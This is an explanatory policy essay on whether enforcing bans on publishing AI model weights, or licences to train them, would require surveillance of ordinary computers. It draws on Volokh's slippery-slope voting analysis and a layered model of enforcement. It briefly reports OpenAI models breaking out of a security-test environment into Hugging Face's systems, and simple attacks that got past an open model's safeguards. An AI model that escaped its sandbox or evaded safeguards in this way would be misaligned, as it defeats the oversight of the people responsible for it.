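# Enforcing limits on the distribution of AI models: when narrow rules need broad powers

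## Model weights and the rules proposed for them

Laws on the distribution of AI models, many of them only proposed, limit who may train, publish or pass on the most capable systems. They mostly concern large language models, which produce text and computer code and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Distributing such a model means transferring its weights, which are a file of numbers.

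### Weights and training

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. A program turns the text so far into lists of numbers, multiplies them by a very large set of stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and repeats this through dozens of layers. The last layer gives a probability for each token that might come next. The program picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The program is short and fairly standard, so almost everything that sets a strong model apart from a weak one is in the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

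A training program sets the weights, starting from random values. It takes a passage of existing text, predicts each next token and compares the prediction with the token that actually follows. The size of the error, or loss, is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a thousand gives a loss of 6.9. The program then uses calculus to find the small change to each weight that would lower the loss, and replaces each weight w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

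After its initial training, a model can continue a text but is not yet a useful assistant. Developers then train it in shorter rounds, on selected examples and on tasks that a person or a program can score, until it follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. The tendency to decline exists only in the weights, so a later user who has the file can weaken or remove it through further training on other examples, which engineers call fine-tuning.

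Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that training Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 4.8 × 10²⁴. Many developers do not publish the number, and Epoch AI labels some of its estimates, including the one for GPT-5, as speculative.

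### Running a model

Running a finished model does not change its weights. A computer loads the file into memory and does one pass of multiplications for each token it produces. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion weights and uses about 22 billion of them for each token. With one multiplication and one addition per weight used, each token takes about 44 billion operations. By this rough estimate, the training run took as much arithmetic as producing a hundred trillion tokens, which is why training a large model takes a data centre and running one does not.

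Memory is the main practical obstacle to running a model. At one byte per weight, Qwen3-235B takes up 235 gigabytes, while a graphics card for a home computer typically holds between 8 and 32. A company can buy or rent a large enough machine, but most individuals cannot, and some open models are far larger still. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The Japanese technology site @IT described it as too large for local use to be realistic, in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Smaller models are also improving. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best systems within a year or less. If that pace has held, a rule about who may have a given capability will concern ordinary computers fairly soon after it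 concerns data centres.

### Hosted access and open weights

A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users send it requests over the internet and get back only its answers. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes a range of arrangements, from systems that a company keeps for internal use to releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. It treats the point at which the weights become public as the most important boundary. Until then, the developer can update its safety filters, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or switch the system off. Afterwards, it can do none of these things to copies that other people hold, and it cannot recall them.

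Some developers attach conditions to their weights. According to @IT, Alibaba released the 27-billion-weight version of its Qwen 3.8-Max under a permissive licence and the 2.4-trillion-weight version under one that limits commercial use. Such conditions are legal terms, and the file works equally well for somebody who ignores them. Many people who use open-weight models, however, never download them, because other companies run the models for them. Airbnb runs its few models of Chinese origin only through approved American service providers, it told Reuters in a story that Hindustan Times published as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Anybody else can still download the same models, but the service provider has some of the powers that the developer gave up, and a government can find it and send it an order.

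The developer's loss of control has uses as well as dangers, as an incident in July 2026 illustrates. OpenAI models undergoing a security test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models for other developers. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with leading hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. It ran the model on its own hardware, so no sensitive data left its machines.

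An attacker gets the same freedom. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested GLM-5.3, the next model in that series. They reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded versions of Claude. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so their comparison needs outside support. There is some, at least on the model's abilities. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet shipped to users and turn them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

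### Two kinds of rule

Two kinds of rule would limit the spread of such models. A publication ban forbids developers from publishing certain weights and anyone who has a copy from passing it on. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September 2026 that would let the federal government block models it considers unsafe. Against an open-weight release, that power would work as a publication ban.

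A training licence requirement forbids anyone to train a model above a certain size without the government's permission. In March 2024, Gladstone AI, a consultancy, proposed one for the most advanced developers in an action plan that the US State Department had commissioned.

Training licences normally apply above a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation. The threshold is hard to choose because training methods improve. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have covered GPT-4 but not Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 of January 2026, which took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, against 126 for the original GPT-4. A government that wanted to keep covering models of a given ability would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring in more developers, including smaller ones.

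Enforcing either rule against a few large companies requires no unusual powers. Their names and addresses are public, they have assets to lose, and inspectors can visit their data centres. Enforcing the rules against other people is harder. Once somebody publishes or leaks a set of weights, people can share the file as they share pirated films, over file-sharing networks, through foreign websites or on a disk in the post. A person who wants to train without a licence can look for a cloud company that does little to check its customers. To stop all of this, a state would have to know what people keep on their computers, what passes over their internet connections, and what software they write and share.

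The central question is therefore whether enforcing a publication ban or a training licence requires control over ordinary people's devices, connections and code. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has described how a government might gain such control without having set out to, because poor compliance with a rule creates support for more intrusive ways of enforcing it. This process, here called an enforcement-need slope, differs from officials later using powers built for AI for an unrelated purpose, which could happen even if everybody obeyed the original rule.

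Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage in the chain from chip to user that most activity must pass through and that few parties control, such as the manufacture of advanced chips. If enough chokepoints exist, a state could leave private computers alone. It is much less clear that they exist for a file that thousands of people already have than for chips.

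### Why the question became urgent in 2026

A ban on publishing model weights would have achieved little while downloadable models were clearly weaker than hosted ones. By the end of 2026, the best downloadable models trailed by about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that a hosted model had first reached 93 days earlier. Open-weight models had also become useful for hacking, and by July, when Kimi K3 was released, both the American and the Chinese governments were signalling that they might restrict them.

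The 93-day figure comes from one researcher's calculation on one index. Raschka used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, because it puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available proprietary model with an equal or higher score and counted the days since its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The leading hosted model in December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Developers may also have had equally strong models in private before releasing them, in which case open-weight models are further behind the best existing systems than behind the best on sale.

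Other measurements give longer lags. In May, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since the start of the year on its own index. For hacking ability, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July that GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months, depending on the kind of task, while earlier open-weight models had trailed by six to ten. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, gave six to seven months for GLM-5.3. The two institutes used different tests, so their results do not show whether the gap in hacking ability widened between summer and autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* forecasts a lag of up to nine months for Chinese models, on the grounds that their developers are losing access to rented American chips and that American companies have made it harder to train new models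 on the outputs of theirs. The forecast depends on both obstacles holding.

For a lawmaker who fears AI-assisted hacking, six or seven months is probably a better planning figure than three because it measures hacking ability, though it is still a short time. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had strong abilities of the same kind. Going by Barry's figure, GLM-5.3 may have been somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview, so the real head start may have been a little longer than five months.

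Where the leading open-weight models come from matters as much as how far they trail the hosted frontier. The strongest American one in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days, about twice the 93 days of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. A publication ban that bound only American developers would have removed Ergo and left the 93-day gap unchanged. To keep Kimi K3.1 Pro from people in the United States, the government would need either China's cooperation or a way to act on American downloads, hosting companies or hardware.

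## How a weakly enforced ban can lead to a stronger one

A legislature can end up with a harsh law that most of its members would have rejected at the start, even though none of them has changed their mind. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), Volokh explains how poor compliance with a mild law can lead to this. His argument depends on how people rank the options and does not require a logical connection between the mild law and the harsh one.

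### Preferring both extremes to the middle

Volokh's main example is marijuana. Suppose it is legal and a legislature is considering a ban. There are three positions: no ban (0), a ban that the police enforce lightly (A), and a ban that they enforce harshly, with intrusive searches and strict penalties (B). One might expect a person who wants no ban to prefer a light ban to a strict one. Scholars of voting call such preferences single-peaked, because a graph of them has one high point and falls on either side. If everybody's preferences are single-peaked and neither extreme has a majority, the people in the middle decide. They vote with the supporters of strict enforcement to adopt the light ban, and then with the opponents of any ban to keep it light.

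Some people would rather keep marijuana legal, but think that an openly flouted law does more harm than a slightly unwise law that the police enforce. They vote against a ban at first, but once a weakly enforced ban is in place, they vote to tighten it. Their preferences are multi-peaked, meaning that they like both extremes better than the middle. Volokh gives the example of William Howard Taft, who opposed national alcohol prohibition before its enactment because he thought it would be difficult or impossible to enforce. Later, as Chief Justice, he upheld warrantless wiretaps against people who broke it.

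The same three positions exist for a ban on publishing model weights. Under a light ban, officials would prosecute a few flagrant offenders, and under a strict one they would also monitor internet connections and search private computers. A legislator with Taft's outlook might vote against the light ban and then, once people were sharing the weights anyway, vote for the monitoring.

### An example with 100 legislators

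The effect is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that 100 legislators, who decide by simple majority, rank the three positions like this:

| Group | Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 30 | No ban (0) | Strict ban (B) | Light ban (A) |
| Moderates | 40 | Light ban (A) | No ban (0) | Strict ban (B) |
| Hardliners | 30 | Strict ban (B) | Light ban (A) | No ban (0) |

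A bill to go straight from no ban to the strict ban fails by 30 votes to 70, because only the hardliners prefer it. A bill for the light ban passes by 70 to 30, with the votes of the moderates and the hardliners. Once the light ban is law, a bill to replace it with the strict ban passes by 60 to 40, because the opponents now side with the hardliners. The moderates, whose votes were needed to pass the light ban, end up with the result they like least.

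Seventy members still prefer no ban to the strict ban, so a bill to repeal it would pass, and after that the light ban would pass again. A majority supports moving from no ban to the light ban, from the light ban to the strict one, and from the strict ban back to none, but no other change. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it. Where the law settles depends on who controls the agenda. A leader who favours strict enforcement can schedule the bill that tightens the ban and never schedule the repeal.

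Volokh's own numbers do not produce a cycle. He assumed that changing the law takes 55% of the votes, since a bill usually has to pass two chambers and get an executive's signature. He also divided the voters into six groups, chosen so that no ban and the strict ban have equal support. The light ban passes with 60%, the tightening passes with 60%, and repeal fails with 50%. The deciding voters are the 20% who dislike the ban but dislike contempt for the law more. If the hardliners were already at 54%, a swing group of 2% would be enough. The 100 legislators in the table would still cycle under a 55% rule, but not under a two-thirds rule, because the light ban would pass with 70 votes and the bill to tighten it would fail with 60.

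Repeal may never happen even if a majority wants it. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003), point out that reversing a policy is often expensive, which makes it harder to undo than to adopt. They describe a country that adopts generous welfare and then restricts immigration to keep down the cost. Its voters have the same three kinds of ranking as the legislators, in shares of 49%, 49% and 2%. Majorities of 51% approve each step, yet 98% of the voters prefer the original position to the final one. The costs of reversing a weights ban might include dismissing an enforcement agency's staff and writing off its equipment. If such costs persuaded 20 of the 40 moderates to put up with the strict ban, repeal would get only 50 votes out of 100 and fail.

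Moderates who foresee this have a reason to vote against the light ban, even though they like it best. If they do, it fails by 30 to 70, although 70 members prefer it to no ban. Volokh calls this loss of a useful compromise the slippery slope inefficiency. He advises people considering a modest rule to ask what enforcement problems it might have, which harsher proposal those problems would make popular, and whether that proposal is likely and harmful enough to justify opposing the modest rule. He also suggests asking whether they can get assurances in advance. The strongest assurance is a constitutional right that rules out the harsher measure. A promise in the statute, such as a clause against searching private computers, is weaker because a later legislature can delete it, though it may hesitate to.

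### Technical need and political need

In these examples, opponents of a ban vote to tighten it because they want people to obey the law, regardless of whether tighter enforcement would work. People may therefore mean two different things when they say that a rule "needs" stronger enforcement. The need is technical if the rule cannot serve its purpose without a new power, and political if officials or voters say it cannot, whether or not they are right.

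Most of the pressures Volokh lists are political. People resent lawbreakers who get away with it. They assume that more enforcement is usually better than less, and they admire persistence, so leaders don't like to be seen giving up or admitting a mistake. A ban may also change who breaks it. Law-abiding marijuana dealers leave the trade and criminals replace them, so voters sympathize less with the typical dealer and are more inclined to support harsh penalties. These pressures can build even without evidence that harsher enforcement would reduce marijuana use.

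Rizzo and Whitman add another mechanism, in which the need for a second policy can be real. The first policy may change people's incentives so that the second becomes more attractive. In their hypothetical example, a state begins to pay for everyone's health care. People then bear less of the cost of risky habits, so they take more risks and the bill to taxpayers rises. Taxpayers who would once have disliked rules about diet or sex now support them to save money.

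A publication ban could work in a similar way. If it drove the files off public sites such as Hugging Face, some of the sharing would move to file-sharing networks, and monitoring internet traffic would become more useful to officials. Rizzo and Whitman note, however, that the slippery slope can operate even when voters do not understand what caused the problem, as long as they dislike the result and believe that more restriction would help.

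To tell whether the need for a new power is technical or political, a legislator would have to know how many violations there are, how many can occur while the rule still serves its purpose (its tolerated leakage), and how much the new power would reduce them. The number of violations is often hard to find when people hide the activity, which makes political claims easier to make.

### Four responses to a failing rule

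In the voting example, the only remedy for disobedience is to enforce the ban harder. Governments can also tolerate the violations, repeal the rule, or apply it to someone who is easier to find than the person who breaks it. The United States repealed Prohibition and, for the most part, its export controls on encryption.

Red-light cameras in California show how these responses can mix. Volokh defended them in a 2001 newspaper article, assuming that the authorities would punish the driver in the photograph. Readers pointed out that drivers could hide their faces with floppy hats and large sunglasses, which might create pressure to punish the car's owner, whoever was driving. He agreed that he had overlooked this enforcement-need slope, although he did not object to punishing owners.

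Much of this has since happened in California. Because running a red light was a criminal offence there, the state had to prove who was driving. The Assembly Committee on Transportation reported in *Automated traffic enforcement system programs* (2025) that some drivers covered their faces and several county courts were reluctant to enforce the tickets. Los Angeles removed its cameras in 2011, partly because its council objected that the only people paying were those who did not know how weak the enforcement was. Many other cities switched theirs off to save money. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that lets cities send a civil penalty to the registered owner instead, according to *Governor Newsom signs the red light camera bill, SB 720* (2025), a statement by Walk SF, a pedestrian group that had campaigned for the law. Cities may also keep the old system.

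This is only weak evidence of a slippery slope. California authorised the cameras in the mid-1990s but took about thirty years to make owners liable, and in the meantime cities mostly tolerated the evasion or stopped using the cameras. The new rule is also milder in some ways. The first fine is $100, down from about $500, and the camera photographs the rear licence plate but not the driver's face. In its own 2025 analysis of the bill, which has the same title, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill bans facial recognition and requires unused images to be destroyed within five business days. The committee still worried that legislators were approving surveillance devices one at a time without considering their combined effect.

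It is also not clear that the change was technically necessary. The Assembly Committee on Transportation cited research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that red-light violations fell by about 40% after Oxnard, California, and Fairfax, Virginia, installed cameras. Oxnard's cameras operated under the old law, so they changed how people drove even though some drivers could escape their tickets. The main complaints in 2025 concerned the cost of the system, the size of the fines and the difficulty of proving cases in court.

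Changing whom a rule binds can also change the votes. Suppose the 100 legislators have a fourth option, a rule that binds only the companies that store models or run them for customers, not private individuals, and every group ranks it second. The opponents like it because companies would mostly obey, the moderates because it spares private computers, and the hardliners because it would stop more sharing than the light ban. This option beats no ban by 70 to 30, the light ban by 60 to 40 and the strict ban by 70 to 30, so the cycle ends there. The result depends on those rankings. The hardliners would probably not rank it second if thousands of people already had the weights, because those people could keep sharing them without any company's help.

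### Objections and limits

Many laws are widely broken for decades without leading to stricter ones. People underpay their taxes and drive too fast, yet California did not authorise speed cameras until 2023, and then only as a pilot in six cities. Copyright has a more mixed record, since several countries have added stronger measures while much copying has continued. In the voting example, if just 10 of the 30 opponents prefer a light ban to a strict one, the bill to tighten it gets 50 votes and fails. Speeding laws are probably stable for this reason, as many voters speed now and then and do not want the police to catch them every time. A ban on publishing weights might be easier to tighten, because few voters are likely to want to share a dangerous model themselves.

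Another objection is that later legislators can still say no. Rizzo and Whitman call this the automaton objection, because those who raise it accuse people who warn of slippery slopes of treating future decision-makers as machines. They answer that many people make such decisions, and none of them controls the outcome. In the table, the moderates vote against the strict ban, but the other 60 members outvote them.

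The later majority may also be right. Legislators who have seen criminals use shared weights in a serious attack might tighten a ban because they have learned more about the danger. In Volokh's numerical example, nobody learns anything, and the slippery slope comes entirely from how people already ranked the options. In practice, he expects new laws to change some people's views too, and an outside observer would find it hard to separate the two effects.

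Volokh describes his vote shares as stylised and expects slippage in "many (though far from all)" real cases. He considers slopes unlikely where preferences are single-peaked, people are well informed and their opinions are firm. A survey might show that too few voters have multi-peaked preferences on a given issue for a slope to be a serious risk. He called for historical case studies, but warned that it is often hard to know whether the first step caused the last or whether the last would have come anyway. After a major AI-assisted attack, for instance, a strict ban on sharing weights might pass in a single vote, whether or not a light ban was already in force. Volokh also notes that if the public thinks something must be done, blocking a modest measure can make a harsh one more likely.

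## Where a rule is enforced and how many people it touches

Whether a ban on sharing weights technically needs intrusive enforcement depends largely on whom officials would have to watch. A few companies make chips and the machines that print them, cloud companies rent out the chips, developers train models on them, websites store the weights, internet providers carry the files, and people run the models on their own computers. A government could enforce a rule at any of these layers, and the parties it would deal with range from a few large companies at the chipmaking layer to most of the population at the user layer.

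### From chip-making machines to personal computers

The counts in this table are rough orders of magnitude and depend on which participants one considers serious rather than marginal.

| Layer | Approximate number of parties | What an inspector would have to see | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of the most advanced chip-printing machines | 1 (ASML, in the Netherlands) | Sales, and where each machine stands | ASML and its customers |
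| Manufacturers of advanced chips | 3 to 5 | Orders, designs and quantities | Manufacturers and chip designers |
| Designers of AI chips | 10 to 20 | Sales and resales | Designers, distributors and large buyers |
| Cloud providers | A few giants and perhaps several hundred smaller firms | Who the customers are and how much computing they use | Providers and customers who rent many chips |
| AI developers | About 20 leading laboratories, thousands of smaller ones | Training runs, security and plans for release | Laboratories and their staff |
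| Hosting sites | Fewer than 10 large ones | Uploaded files and the accounts behind them | Sites and people who upload models |
| Internet providers | Thousands in the United States, tens of thousands of networks worldwide | What customers download | Everybody who uses the internet |
| Personal computers | Hundreds of millions in the United States, over a billion worldwide | Files on the disk and programs in use | Everybody who owns a computer |

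The upper layers involve physical goods. A machine that prints the most advanced chips is about the size of a bus, and its maker installs and services it, so a buyer cannot easily hide it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) contrasts chips, which are scarce and traceable, with software, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. It concludes that regulating computing power is the only realistically enforceable option. That is plausible for new training runs, but limiting chip sales does little about existing weights, because people can run them on chips they already own.

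Control of the upper layers, however, may slow a determined country's developers without stopping them. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, an article about the American debate over open models, argues that chokepoints suited a time when the United States led and others followed. It notes that Chinese companies have kept releasing more capable models despite American export restrictions, but accepts that controls on chip-making equipment still impose real costs and delays.

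There are more cloud providers and developers, but still a manageable number. An inspector could use a provider's billing records to identify a customer who used thousands of chips for several weeks, without reading the customer's data. The number of developers a rule covers is less stable, because the government would have to keep lowering its compute threshold.

An inspector at a hosting site looks mainly at files that are already public. The site can compute a fingerprint of each file and compare it with the fingerprints of banned files, which catches exact copies. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and people often modify open models. According to Just Security, developers have made more than 200,000 derivative models from Alibaba's Qwen family. If a government banned one member of such a family, the site would have to decide which derivatives were similar enough to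 fall under the ban.

Further down, inspection becomes much more intrusive. Because most downloads are encrypted, an internet provider can usually tell which server a customer contacted and how much data moved, but not which file it was. A small model is about the size of a film, so the amount of data reveals little. To identify the file, a state would have to weaken the encryption or put monitoring software on the customer's computer. Software that searched the disk for model weights would also have access to the owner's letters, photographs and medical records.

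### How much enforcement a rule needs

A simple formula makes the difference between these layers concrete. It is illustrative, and its inputs are invented. Let N be the number of parties a rule covers, a the share of them who try to break it in a year, and c the share of those attempts that officials catch in time. The number of violations that get through is

N × a × (1 − c)

Let T be the rule's tolerated leakage, in violations a year. Setting the expression above equal to T and solving for c gives the share that officials have to catch:

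c = 1 − T / (N × a)

If N × a is already below T, the rule needs no detection at all. Otherwise the answer can vary enormously:

| Case | N | a | Attempts a year (N × a) | T | Share to catch (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 20 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Devices, where almost any violation is serious | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9999 |
| Devices, where the rule only protects sales | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 |

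A T of 0.1 means one violation every ten years on average. Officials can miss one attempt in ten with 20 laboratories, but only one in ten thousand with a million devices, even though a much smaller share of device owners try to break the rule. No police force catches 99.99% of any common offence, so a government trying to meet this target would need near-constant monitoring. In the last row, the rule protects the sales of a company that can lose 500 customers a year to illegal copies and remain profitable, so catching half of the attempts is enough.

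The number of parties matters only because it affects the number of attempts. If one device owner in a million tried to break the rule, N × a would be 1 and the necessary c would fall back to 0.9. But officials may still have to inspect everyone's device, because they cannot know in advance who will try.

Checking everyone also produces mistakes. If a scanning program wrongly flags 1% of innocent devices, 9,990 of the 999,000 owners who did nothing wrong would come under suspicion, about ten for each of the 1,000 who tried to break the rule. With the same error rate, yearly checks of 20 laboratories would produce one false alarm roughly every five years, and a laboratory has lawyers to deal with it.

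The formula probably overstates the enforcement needed against people who fear punishment. If the share who try falls in proportion to the chance of escaping, so that a = 0.001 × (1 − c), the million devices produce 1,000 × (1 − c)² violations. Keeping that to 0.1 requires c to be 0.99, which is still demanding but allows a miss rate a hundred times higher than the original formula does. Protecting sales requires c to be only about 0.29. Deterrence does not work on people who expect to die in an attack or who live in a country that will not prosecute them.

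### What one leak changes

Under a publication ban, the first row of the table applies as long as only the laboratories have the weights. If a laboratory publishes a model or a thief steals it, anyone who downloads the file can pass it on. Officials must then watch computer owners, as in the second row, and the necessary c rises from 0.9 to 0.9999, even though the rule and the danger are the same.

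Nobody can recall leaked copies of a model, so even good enforcement at the laboratories only delays a leak. At a rate of 0.1 leaks a year, the chance of at least one leak is roughly 10% in any one year and 63% within ten years if the risk stays the same. The delay may still be valuable if defenders use it, or if the model is out of date by the time it leaks.

After a leak, officials also have to decide what they are trying to prevent. If they want to make the file unavailable again, T stays close to zero, because one person who still has a copy can spread it to everyone else. If they want to limit the harm people do with it, T depends on how much damage a single user can cause. Limiting harm may require far less intrusion, particularly if few people have the hardware to run the model.

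### Who could run a leaked model

Users can reduce the memory a model needs by rounding its weights. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the memory but lowers the quality of the answers somewhat, because each weight can take only 16 values. At 4 bits, or half a byte, a model with 7 billion weights needs 3.5 gigabytes, so most laptops and many phones can run it. A model with 2.8 trillion weights, slightly larger than the biggest version of Qwen 3.8-Max, needs 1.4 terabytes, or 400 times as much.

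The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top graphics card for games, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding 1.4 terabytes would take 44 of them. If each cost $2,500, the cards alone would cost about $110,000. A single server with eight data-centre cards of 192 gigabytes each could also hold that much, with little room left for the working data a model needs while it runs. Companies, universities, government agencies and well-funded criminal groups can afford such equipment. Others would have to rent it, and the rental company could check who they were and what they were doing.

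Models such as Qwen3-235B use only a fraction of their weights for each token, but a home computer still has to keep all of them available because different tokens use different weights. According to a comparison by the blog Intelligibberish (2026), this design saves computation but not memory, and the biggest open models are likely to stay on cloud servers for most users. The comparison lists a 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.6 among the models that are practical on one home graphics card. At 4 bits its weights take up 13.5 gigabytes, and on a card one generation older than the RTX 5090 it produces 30 to 40 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

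Hardware therefore limits N after a very large model leaks, at least at first. But an organisation that can run the model can also use its answers to train a smaller one (distillation), which might fit on a home computer. Independent developers are also closing the gap between the leading models and those that run at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models running on a single RTX 5090, a home graphics card, lagged the leading ones by 6 to 12 months. In its data, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on an index by Artificial Analysis in December 2024, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 30 billion weights scored 53 less than eight months later.

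Such scores may overstate the ability of small models, whose developers are more likely to tune them for particular tests, and Epoch AI warns that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 tests, supports this warning for larger models. It puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on tests whose questions are secret. If small models have a similar weakness, a year or more is a safer guess for the consumer lag than six months.

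More recent claims are less careful. The investor Tunguz wrote in 2026 that a Google model small enough for a phone matched GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of 23 months earlier, but he relied on a single coding test. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk to software engineers, Osman (2026) forecast that within about 18 months one RTX 5090 graphics card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, the one Hugging Face used to investigate the July break-in. If he is right, running a model that capable would no longer require access to a large server, and anyone with an expensive gaming computer could do it without any leak or theft. How fast this happens depends partly on developers continuing to publish small models, so a publication ban that bound all of them would probably slow it.

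### When almost no leakage is tolerable

The case for watching everybody is strongest when a single violation would be a catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines physicists discovering an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret for long, because others would rediscover it, and they could not remove such common materials from circulation. Punishment would deter most people, but he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use the bomb regardless of the consequences. If each of them destroyed a city, civilisation would not survive.

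One in a million is about 340 people in a country the size of the United States. With a T of 0.1, the state would have to stop more than 99.97% of them beforehand, because arresting them afterwards would be no use. Bostrom concludes that such a world would need policing able to stop any individual with extremely high reliability. He illustrates this with a device that everybody wears around the neck. Computers would continuously analyse recordings from its cameras and microphones. He suggests that if it cost about $140 per person per year, the whole world could have it for less than 1% of global output. The system would also have to work in every country, because an attacker could otherwise prepare in one that refused it.

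This argument is conditional, since Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology remains to be discovered. He also largely leaves it to others to discuss the well-known dangers of mass surveillance, such as its usefulness to despots. And he describes cases where a few violations do not matter. Dangerous levels of greenhouse gases, for example, take a long time to build up, so a government can penalise polluters after the fact and tolerate some going unpunished.

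It matters which of these cases AI models resemble. GLM-5.3 can build working attacks on Firefox, which is serious, but users can install the security fixes, and defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first. In Bostrom's terms, a period of vulnerability ends when protection becomes affordable. Mishcon de Reya thinks that designers of computer systems should assume attackers have capable AI, just as designers of encryption assume an attacker knows their algorithm. Every improvement in protection raises T, and so reduces the share of violations that officials have to catch.

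Help with biological weapons would be closer to the catastrophic case, because one release of a pathogen might kill millions of people and defences take time to build. Even then, a government may not have to search private computers for the model. An attacker would still need DNA, and Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make it to order, so that people could not simply buy machines to make their own. Enforcement would then again involve only a few parties. This approach would fail if suitable machines were already common, just as controls on glass and batteries would fail in his imaginary world.

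### When partial enforcement is enough

Most laws have a much higher T. In *Code 2.0*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (2006) calls it a fallacy to think that control must be perfect to be effective. People can pick locks, but locks are still useful. He argues that governments can often get effective control by regulating the companies that carry or design a technology instead of its users. In 1994 the US Congress required telephone companies to build networks that the police could wiretap. There were few such companies, and officials could easily check whether they had complied.

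Lessig calls this approach a regulatory two-step, in which the state first makes behaviour easier to regulate and then regulates it. His example outside computing is London, which required number plates that cameras could read, installed the cameras, and in 2003 began charging drivers to enter the centre. Traffic there was down 15% after 18 months, and this did not depend on catching every driver. American limits on encryption were similarly uneven in their effect, since enthusiasts ignored them but Netscape and IBM did not.

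A rule meant to keep untested models out of banks, hospitals and popular apps could be enforced through intermediaries. Large companies would obey it to protect their contracts and reputations, and cloud providers could refuse to run the models for others. Some hobbyists would still use them, but that would not defeat the rule's purpose. The same rule would do much less against a criminal gang, since the people most willing to evade the intermediaries are also the most likely to misuse the model.

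The choice of intermediary therefore matters. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) uses the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman's test for when to make a third party responsible for stopping other people's wrongdoing. The wrongdoing should be serious and hard to deter directly, and private incentives to prevent it should be inadequate. The third party must be able to prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have, and to detect it at reasonable cost. Hosting sites could probably meet all these conditions for a model that its developer still controls. After a leak, they could no longer prevent distribution reliably, because people could share the file without them.

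Copyright owners had already faced this problem with file-sharing programs. Once the programs no longer relied on a central service, there was often no company left that could stop the copying. Zittrain predicted that pressure would then move to software developers, whom regulators might ask to write programs that could be altered or disabled after installation. Regulators might also ask the makers of operating systems and antivirus programs, which already receive automatic updates, to switch off other people's software. An order to a few companies would then take effect on hundreds of millions of private computers.

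A similar order could require operating systems to refuse to open banned weights. Although N would be perhaps five, as with a rule for large companies, the burden would fall on everyone who owned a computer. Someone determined to run the model could also install a different operating system. Zittrain opposed such orders partly because they are so easy to carry out that a short-lived panic among regulators could become a lasting restriction. He also thought that software authors who chose not to build in automatic updates should not have to add them to make regulation easier.

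## What can still be done after weights are released or leaked

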